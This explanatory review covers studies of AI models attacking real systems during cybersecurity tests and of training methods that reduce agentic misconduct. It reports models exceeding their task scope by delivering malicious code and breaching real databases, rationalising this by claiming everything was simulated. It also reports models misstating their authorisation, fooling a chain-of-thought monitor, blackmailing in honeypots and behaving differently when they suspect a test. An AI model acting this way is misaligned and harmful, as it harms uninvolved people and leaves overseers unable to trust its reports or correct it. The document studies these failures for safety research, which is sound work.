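Mythos 5 usually gave reasons when it claimed that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared in models' answers. The most common, in about 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 cited the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted in the exercise, but many human programmers use the same assistant.

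Other arguments were circular. In about a third of its answers, Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise must be solvable, so the organisers must control the maintainer. That follows only if attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 also treated the project's match with the theme of the exercise as evidence, although it had found the project by searching for ones that matched. In about one answer in eight, it argued that dates in 2026 showed the environment to be artificial, although the year was in fact 2026.

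All 15 kinds of argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability can't explain them. The researchers see this as evidence of motivated reasoning aimed at completing the task.

The one-sidedness of the bad arguments is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks. The maintainer was a real person, so good arguments were available only for that conclusion. A stronger test would use a task that could proceed only if the maintainer were real. If the bad arguments then favoured that conclusion, the model's incentive to continue the task would be the obvious explanation. Still, Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued with the task, without new evidence, and motivated reasoning would explain that.

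### A hundred more scenarios

One incident might be a fluke, so AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which a model could attack people unrelated to its task. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. AISI tested eight models with their cyber safeguards off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, as a share of runs, and the main reason found in the models' chains of thought when they did not.

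| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
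| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it thought the attack would not work. A more capable model with the same priorities would find fewer obstacles, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These reasons come from the models' own writing, and the researchers call the classification of them only indicative. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

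AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra is hard to compare with the others, however, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. Attacking an imaginary maintainer still exceeded its instructions, but that is different from attacking someone Astra believed was real.

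### Reading the evidence with and without a task

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, examined four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during capture-the-flag challenges. The models were told that there was no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. The cyber safeguards were off here too, but unlike in AISI's incident, the intrusions succeeded. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, then used credentials leaked by a machine that installed it to enter a real company's database.

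Anthropic identified two problems, biased reasoning (much the same as motivated reasoning) and recklessness (a willingness to pursue a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic had seen milder forms before. In a business simulation, for instance, Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing, which the model had earlier described as unethical. AISI's experiments all concerned cybersecurity, and Fable 5's conduct suggests that the problem isn't confined to that field.

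To measure the bias, Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, without the history of the task. These instances judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as real after only 1% of its actions, treated it as part of a simulation after 72%, and ignored the question of whether it was real after the rest.

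The comparison is not quite fair to Mythos 5. Nobody asked it during the incident whether each item was real, and it had reason to expect a simulation, since its instructions said that it had no internet access and the exercise was partly simulated. A strong expectation can justify discounting a few contrary signs. But they should still add up:

new odds = old odds × P(sign | real) / P(sign | simulated)

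If the odds that the internet is real start at 1 to 99, seven independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation raise them to 128 to 99, slightly better than even. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, but the signs it met were not independent, because a perfect copy of the internet would account for all of them. Such a copy is very improbable, though, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in one.

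Mythos 5's answers also changed at a suspicious time. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to publishing the package. It then fell to about 15% within a few hundred actions and was near zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating.

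Anthropic also used a tool that describes the network's internal activity in words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool's description included signs that the situation was real, but the model's own text did not. Because the tool's descriptions can contain made-up details, Anthropic treats this only as weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express.

### Changing one fact at a time

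Anthropic altered the record just before Mythos 5 committed itself to the plan, adding clearer signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue from there. This was in effect a test with contrast pairs. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but this made no measurable difference to its conduct. It carried on with the plan in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before.

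When the researchers added a line stating explicitly that the host was on the public internet and not a copy, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the package there, though in 22% of runs it searched for a simulated place to publish it. This is evidence against complete indifference to real victims. Any remaining doubt about whether the host was real seems to have been enough for the model to continue.

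Reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The message seems to have acted as a cue, because three turns of work should not have weakened its effect so much if the model had absorbed the reason for the limit. This decline may also explain why Mythos 5 usually obeyed "DO NOT ATTACK" but tried a forbidden route in 7 of 10 of AISI's original runs, where the instruction was much further back.

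Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently in one of the four incidents, when it attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It said the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. When Anthropic added a business record confirming that the company was real, the share of runs in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's systems fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read pages or data. An explicit message from the user reduced the share to zero.

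Opus 4.7 therefore responded to a relevant fact and ignored one that added nothing new, as a deliberating model should. But it rarely looked for the relevant fact on its own, questioning ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, it admitted every time that nobody had. A trained response to notices forbidding access could produce the same results as deliberation, since Anthropic did not test other ways of conveying that the company had never agreed.

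An internal research model with abilities similar to Mythos 5's fell between the two. In the original run, it broke into several outside systems, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic replayed that moment many times, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so this apparent deliberation was rare. Replacing the company's name with a fictional one reduced the rate to zero, which suggests that the company being real did influence the model, but not very much.

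### Starting an attack and stopping one

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside AISI's investigation, examined the attack on the software project and called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's replays. When replayed from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers.

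This helps to explain AISI's results. Järviniemi and colleagues added their clarifications when Mythos 5 already had a plan and was about to act on it, so they were testing whether it would stop. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because in Anthropic's September experiment, signs that the internet was real made no difference even before Mythos 5 had committed to a course of action.

The edits also differed in content. In September, Anthropic supplied evidence that the internet was real and left Mythos 5 to work out what followed. In October, the edited reasoning already contained the moral point that somebody might get hurt. Mythos 5 may often have failed to get from the thought that the internet was real to the thought that somebody might get hurt. This possibility fits well with Cushman's suggestion that mental steps can themselves be habits. A model may reliably ask whom an action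 could harm when it gets a request in chat, but not when it is partway through a technical task.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for these attacks is that Mythos 5's good conduct depended on habits that the new setting did not trigger. Many attacking runs contain no reasoning about harm, and adding the thought of harm early in the model's reasoning made attacks much rarer. Reminders also worked while they were fresh, as cues for a habit would. But a habit was sometimes triggered. In one case, Mythos 5 objected that uploading its package to the real repository would be a real attack and not okay, but then argued past the objection by deciding it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

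That exchange suggests a second explanation, that Mythos 5 deliberated but its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. Its bad arguments and the reversal in how it read the evidence support this, as does an experiment on the internal research model. When Anthropic gave that model a permitted way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target had gone down. Once it was allowed to give up, it had less reason to persuade itself that strangers' systems were part of the exercise.

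However, motivated reasoning in its usual form cannot explain everything. If a false belief had been guiding Mythos 5, its conduct should have changed when the belief did. In AISI's experiment and Anthropic's September one, the model's statements about reality changed a lot while its actions stayed much the same. The claim that everything was simulated seems to be a justification made after the decision, like the defence offered by Haidt's lawyer, rather than a premise of it. Mythos 5 sometimes kept making this claim even when explicitly instructed not to attack.

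Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete their tasks, regardless of the evidence. They stress that their support for this is indirect, because they know little about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records from training, but it did not increase as training went on. This counts against the idea that the training tasks directly rewarded the bias, though the tasks may have failed to remove a tendency that was there from the start.

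The third explanation is that training Mythos 5 to answer questions well did not carry over to long, difficult tasks. AISI raises this because the model's answers and actions diverged even when both started from the same summary. Fable 5's conduct in business similarly diverged from its views on price-fixing. But the length of the task can't be essential, because Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo would judge a false hospital report wrong and then submit it in a task that required only a single-letter answer.

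A question also prompts the model to consider harm, but that does not seem to be the only difference between answering a question and carrying out a task. Anthropic tested whether asking about harm mid-task would stop an attack, using the record of the run in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. When the model admitted that real harm was possible, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

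These explanations can all be partly true, but they don't apply equally to each model. Opus 4.7 mostly seems to have lacked the habit of checking whether it had permission, and it responded well once it saw the answer. Mythos 5 had more opportunities to recognise the harm and more often argued itself out of doing so. Its failure is more worrying because further thinking would not reliably have corrected it.

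Biased reasoning can also mislead overseers. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads chains of thought for signs of sabotage or severe recklessness. The monitor would have missed Mythos 5's publication of the malicious package because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### When a model suspects a test

Newer Claude models attack much less often. In Anthropic's simulated replications, which had no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Bot Mutiny reports that in the October replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of cases. AISI's 100 scenarios showed a similar trend.

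The size of the improvement is uncertain, whatever its cause. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had attack rates of about 30% in Anthropic's replications but 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. The two tests counted different actions and set up the tasks differently, so neither figure is much use for predicting how often these models would attack in a third setting.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes the cause harder to establish because it can change what the model does. Lynch and colleagues had already seen this in 2025, in a version of the blackmail test that told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

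A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so a test can overstate the danger. The test can also understate the danger if the model thinks somebody is testing its ethics and behaves better than usual. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote about the possibility of an ethics test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when researchers asked afterwards. The newer Claude models raised the possibility far more often. In the runs based on the original incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that suspecting an ethics test generally led models not to attack.

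AISI therefore does not attribute the improvement to better training. Bot Mutiny quotes AISI as saying that greater awareness makes the cause "unclear". XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic is more optimistic and suggests that better training may have contributed. Anthropic has some evidence for this from a separate test of biased reasoning, in which more training exercises in good conduct reduced the bias. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of bias among Anthropic's production models.

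Anthropic is also cautious about its own replications. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true in these replications. That makes the models harder to blame, but Mythos 5 had expressed the same belief while attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models also showed awareness of being in a simulation outside tests, in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal deployment traffic. They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

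If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, its good conduct would be a habit whose cue was present whenever researchers were measuring and often absent otherwise. The newer models may not be like this. A careful agent might notice that a situation looks like a test, but decline to attack strangers because the attack would harm them, and mention only the test in its chain of thought. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to vary how much a scenario looks like a test while keeping the possible harm the same. AISI says it is working on more realistic simulations.

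In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to the uncertainty that the incidents created, not to worse results from the new models.

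## Training on examples compared with training on reasons

Anthropic thinks better training may be partly why newer Claude models attack strangers less often, but developers disagree about what such training should contain. They can show a model only examples of good conduct, or also teach it why the conduct is good. Examples alone might leave the model with habits that depend on familiar cues, whereas reasons might guide it in cases that no example covered.

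### Rules and explained values

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules than Claude's constitution does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that users and developers cannot override and a larger set of defaults that they can change. Most of the hard rules prohibit things like contributing to physical harm.

OpenAI's best argument for rules is that intelligence cannot settle questions of value. A capable model can solve a mathematics problem without detailed rules because the problem has a right answer, but people disagree about what it means to be "helpful and safe". If that were the model's only instruction, the model would decide for itself what to refuse, and others would have no definite rule to dispute. A published rule lets users tell whether a refusal is a bug or a deliberate choice, and OpenAI can revise the rule openly.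 Rules also make a model's behaviour more predictable when it knows little about the user's intentions or about safeguards outside the conversation.

Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to an experienced professional, whom people trust to use judgment instead of following a checklist. They want Claude to understand its situation well enough that it could write the rules itself and find the best action in cases the rules did not anticipate. They still favour firm rules where mistakes would have very serious consequences, or where somebody could exploit a model open to persuasion. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. The company explains in *Claude’s new constitution* that it changed its approach because it believes models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways.

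The two companies' approaches may be converging. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values so that models can use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. But Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

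Training experiments can address only part of the dispute. OpenAI writes its specification mainly for people, and the benefits of a public rule that people can criticise do not depend on how models learn. Anthropic's claim that explained values generalise better is about learning, so experiments can test it. OpenAI also acknowledges the problem behind this claim, that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in new situations.

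### Refusals with and without reasons

After Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in Lynch and colleagues' simulated company, Anthropic looked for training that would prevent such behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. Before any further training, the model's average rate of misconduct was 22% across three honeypot tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

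The researchers first trained the model on examples of an assistant resisting temptations very like the ones in the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant did not give in. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15%.

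The researchers then generated responses with instructions added to the system prompt, the text that sets out how a model should behave throughout a conversation. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted the instructions before training, so the model had to learn to respond this way without them. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger training set of about 85 million tokens.

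The assistant behaved well and gave some reasons in both sets of transcripts, but it wrote more about ethics in the second. In one transcript from that set, it could alter performance data that will be used to compare it unfairly with another system. It calls altering the data falsification, and plans to document the problem and raise it through the proper channels. In a transcript from the first set, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing boats writes mostly about its goals and the dangers of a rival system, then briefly rejects sabotage because it would compromise its integrity.

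Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. The improvement is impressively large, but the two sets of transcripts differed in more than their reasons. The first set consisted of responses the model already tended to give. Training pushes a model hardest towards words to which it assigns low probability, as in Lyu and colleagues' account of refusals, so a model learns little from its own typical answers. Responses written under special instructions are less predictable once those instructions are removed, so the model would learn more from them whatever their subject. The responses in the second set may also have described better actions, such as objecting openly to an unfair comparison. A stricter test would keep the actions the same and replace the ethical reasoning with equally unexpected text on another subject.

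One of the researchers' variations suggests that something besides the reasons also matters. Before some well-behaved responses, they inserted an instruction to "stop at nothing" to achieve the goal, and found that training on these examples reduced misconduct further. The instruction strengthens the temptation but adds no argument for resisting it.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The most efficient training data was 3 million tokens of conversation in which users faced ethical dilemmas and asked the assistant for advice. The assistant itself faced no temptations. One user, responsible for cybersecurity at a power grid, asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only measures that are easy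 to reverse.

This dataset reduced misconduct as much as the 85 million tokens of temptations did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also produced better results on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The improvement is more surprising because the model was trained on conversations, while the honeypot tests required it to act.

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude do most of the work of creating the data. Claude invented a dilemma based on part of the constitution, then wrote and revised the user's message. Next, it drafted an answer under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. The researchers left out some of these steps to see which mattered.

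| Further training given to Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in honeypot tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same with more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same with more ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without revising the users' messages | 2% |
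| Advice to users, without rewriting the final answers | 19% |

Training on the advice without the final rewriting was hardly better than no training, so having the model advise other people is not enough by itself. This result is especially puzzling because Claude had written the unrevised answers under instructions to follow the constitution, and similar instructions had worked well for the temptations. The experiment does not show whether the rewriting improved the reasons, the advice itself or both.

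Anthropic trained two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the artificial temptations. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which did not have this training. This is what one would expect if Sonnet 4.5 had learned a habit of resisting one recognisable kind of temptation.

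Those models also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. In those experiments too, training on temptations similar to those in the test could nearly eliminate misconduct on that test without reducing it on Anthropic's broader measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common.

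### Better habits or more deliberation

Claude's extended thinking, its version of thinking mode, was turned off in all the datasets that Kutasov and colleagues used to compare examples with reasons. The reasoning in the data was part of the answer a user would see. The model learned to explain good conduct, but the training did not directly show it how to work out what to do before answering. The comparison therefore does not establish that examples teach habits and reasons teach deliberation.

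The improvement could therefore come from better habits. A model might learn to associate the chance to gain from someone's secret with words like "coercion" and "integrity", and those words could lead it to refuse. This habit would apply to more situations than a refusal learned for blackmail alone, but it would still be a response to a cue.

An example from the blackmail test shows how much training on the advice changed the model's written reasoning. Before training, models that chose blackmail often called it a grey area and then put their assigned goal first. After training, the model listed five options. It rejected blackmail and gossip, considered raising concerns about the rushed timetable, and noticed that the chief executive had already approved its replacement. That last point comes from the emails, so the model was at least taking in details of the case rather than just making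 a general speech about integrity. The example does not show whether such details determined its choice, and the same uncertainty applies to the statements about survival that Macar and colleagues removed.

The honeypot tests cannot settle this, because the right answer is nearly always to resist the temptation, so a model that had become timid about private information would score perfectly. A more informative test would pair two versions of a scenario. The executive's secret would be an affair in one and, in the other, a fraud that the model had explicit authority to report to the auditors. A deliberating model should report the fraud and keep quiet about the affair, while a model that had only learned to avoid using secrets would keep quiet about both.

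Training on reasons might also produce the more flexible habits that Ryle and Annas describe, since the advice covers many problems and links each recommendation to particular facts. If so, the model's direct answers should change when consent or authority changes. Its answers with thinking on would not be enough to show that it has these habits.

### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities might have generalised to bad conduct, or the safety training might have left gaps. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. They suggest that when the model acted as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI would in such a story,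 based on its pretraining data, which included a lot of science fiction.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that a network has to simulate the people and characters in text to predict it well. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the assistant, without fundamentally changing what kind of thing it is. This would explain why training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research. Under this theory, the model learned to cheat and also inferred that its character was the sort that cheats. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented the sabotage, since cheating on request implies nothing bad about the character.

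In one of the honeypot tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is quite good evidence of a habit, as defined here, because the AI's name is irrelevant to whether sabotage is wrong. However, misconduct was still common when the AI was named Claude, so the change of name explains only part of the problem.

Another result fits the same account but doesn't involve reasons. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary training conversations in which users made harmful requests, and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were no use in answering them. With these additions, training improved the model's conduct in the honeypot tests somewhat faster. Perhaps the model had partly learned to behave well only when a prompt looked like a plain chat, and the additions taught it to behave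 the same way elsewhere. Training a habit in more varied contexts can evidently help in new situations, even if the model understands nothing more about why the conduct is right.

### Documents and stories

If misconduct comes from expectations learned in pretraining, more text like the pretraining data might change those expectations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore trained models on artificial documents, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, that discussed Claude's constitution or described AI systems acting in accordance with it. They then trained the models on ordinary conversations, mainly to teach the chat format.

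They also added fictional stories, which can describe a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. About 12,000 of them showed an AI with good "mental health", for example setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Many were about ordinary exchanges with users, and none targeted blackmail. Adding the stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure. The researchers aren't sure whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

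Training on a large collection of documents that emphasised positive stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is much higher than Sonnet 4's 22% because these experiments began with a base model and used different tests, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. A rate of 19% is high, but blackmail was still falling as the researchers added documents.

Kutasov and colleagues argue that the models acted on the constitution rather than only memorising it, because those that remembered it best also blackmailed least. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve memory and conduct separately. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The difference persisted in Opus 4.5, so even that model had not fully adopted the character it could describe.

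The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the documents, and trained them all further on tasks that reward harmless conduct. The three versions kept their advantage. This was a fairly easy test because the later training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. Much current reinforcement learning instead rewards success at programming and other tasks.

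### One set of examples, two lessons

The results from Claude do not show how a reason changes what a model learns from an example. Li, Wichers and colleagues studied this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) with an experiment about cheese. They first taught a model the content of a specification by training it on artificial documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They then showed it examples of the desired behaviour.

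Researchers wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One attributed them to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. The researchers trained two copies of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, each on documents about a different specification, and then trained both on the same conversations about cheese.

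The copy trained on the affordability documents went on to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations about cheese were consistent with either value, or with just a taste for certain cheeses, so the documents must have caused the difference.

Part of each new preference might have come directly from the documents about affordability or America. Li and colleagues checked this with models trained on the documents and on general instructions but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the values less strongly in new areas. The cheese conversations therefore strengthened a value even though they never mentioned it, presumably because the documents had linked it to cheese.

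This experiment is the clearest evidence that reasons can control how a model generalizes from its training. It does not show that the model deliberates, because "affordable" can become a cue as easily as "cream cheese". A test similar to outcome devaluation would be better. If the model learned that Brie had become cheaper than cream cheese, a preference based on affordability should switch to Brie, while a habit tied to the names of cheeses should not.

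Li and colleagues then applied the method to the agentic misalignment test, a family of scenarios that includes blackmail. Their specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about being replaced. They trained the model first on the documents, then on examples of good answers in single-turn conversations without tools.

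| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Reasoned examples alone | 48% | 14% |
| Documents followed by examples | 5% | 7% |

The middle row comes from a version of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about its specification, with examples that included chains of thought. Examples alone helped Qwen3 a great deal and Qwen2.5 much less. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. The documents also worked well with examples that contained no chains of thought. In both models, this combination did better than examples with chains of thought but no documents.

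That result also supports distinguishing the reasons a model is trained on from the reasoning it writes out. A model can learn why it should accept being replaced without practising that argument in a chain of thought. Li and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, because training a model's chains of thought directly might make them less useful for monitoring the model.

The scenarios were more familiar to the models than the change from chat to email suggests. The specification dealt directly with self-preservation and goal protection, the motives the test is designed to provoke. The models had to apply a lesson in a new format, but their training documents had already covered the temptation at length. Good conduct in scenarios about hospital billing or price-fixing would be stronger evidence that they had learned something general.

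### How much the amount of training matters

The advantage of the documents depends on how many examples the model sees. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach comparable results. Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many when the examples included chains of thought, and about a sixtieth when they did not.

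At the highest volumes, Qwen3 did about as well with reasoned examples alone as with documents and examples together, and misconduct was close to zero in both cases. The researchers conclude that the method might not keep its advantage in models that are trained heavily in reasoning, but that a harder test might reveal a difference, since neither approach had much room to improve. They ran this comparison with only one random seed, so the exact point where the results converge is uncertain.

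When examples are scarce, an explanation indicates which of many possible lessons the model should draw. With enough varied examples, the model may find the same lesson without an explanation, or it may learn enough separate responses to pass the test. Either could produce Qwen3's near-zero scores, but the two would have different consequences in an unfamiliar setting.

### Explanations compared with more rules

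The experiments described so far compare reasons with examples. Li and colleagues also compared reasons with more detailed rules, which is closer to the dispute between the two companies' specifications. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the explained version. They then trained Qwen models on equal amounts of material from each.

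Both longer specifications reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. This partly supports OpenAI's view that detail helps, and it weakens the claim that models need explanations to handle new cases. However, five short rules are a weak baseline for either approach, and they do not fairly represent OpenAI's specification, which contains background values, worked examples and guidance for difficult cases.

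Explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing what the researchers call policy misuse, a kind of motivated reasoning in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases when trained on the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3 the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%, differences too small to be strong evidence by themselves.

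A plausible reason for this pattern is that a rule against unauthorised disclosure leaves room to argue that some disclosure counts as authorised. If the model has also learned that the rule protects people from coercion, that argument fails, because the victim would be coerced either way. Adding subrules closes particular loopholes, but the model may find others. Explanations might also fail, for instance if a model persuaded itself that the purpose of a rule did not apply to its case. In the attacks on real systems, Mythos 5 repeatedly argued that nobody real was involved, and understanding why harm matters does not protect against that argument.

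### Results from other companies

Nearly all the evidence for training on reasons comes from one company, Anthropic. Li and Wichers did their research in an Anthropic fellowship programme, and Kutasov, lead author on *Teaching Claude Why*, was one of their advisers. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may depend on details specific to Anthropic's training.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* provides partial support. It reports an attempt to adapt both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model on single-turn conversations like Anthropic's advice conversations and tested it in four less familiar settings, including one where it played a therapist whose client had delusions and another where it worked as an agent under pressure to break rules. The conversations improved its conduct in every setting, by varying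 amounts. Training on synthetic documents helped in most settings, but the team spent many weeks without positive results and often damaged the model's other abilities.

The researchers' results confirm that good advice carries over to new settings, but they don't show why, because the researchers did not compare conversations that gave reasons with conversations that did not. The researchers also saw how easily examples can teach a bad habit. They trained the model on many examples of asking for clarification when a request was vague, and it then asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the dataset contained too few cases where asking was unnecessary.

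Google DeepMind suspects that short lists of traits cause the same problem, because every document then shows the trait in action. The list that worked best also explained how to weigh traits against one another and when not to follow them. The researchers did not test the effect of these explanations separately, but the result suggests that explaining values helps partly because the model learns when a value stops applying. Their early models could name the desired traits well before they showed them in conversation, which is another reason to doubt that remembering a constitution amounts to following it.

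OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports mostly negative results from training models on stories about AI. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose well, and a second copy on 230,000 documents in which they chose badly. The documents included the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. A third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

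On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On broader chat tests, the copies trained on stories about good AI and those trained on stories about bad AI mostly scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, all three did equally well on average. If models simply imitated whatever AI behaviour their training stories described, the two sets of stories should have produced a larger difference.

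The results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI used someone else's collection of stories and did not teach the model a specification or follow the stories with examples of good conduct. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents without such examples were also much less effective than documents combined with them. Later training also matters, since Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct and OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Anthropic itself doubts whether the persona selection model will still describe models given longer and more intensive post-training.

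### Understanding the case or recognising a test

OpenAI's stories about good AI led to better conduct than its stories about bad AI on only a few tests, including the blackmail test. But copies trained on either set of stories did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test, though the stories made a substantial difference on only two tests, one of which was blackmail. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misconduct of any kind may make the topic more prominent to the model. It also warns that such training could make models better at recognising tests instead of making them behave better.

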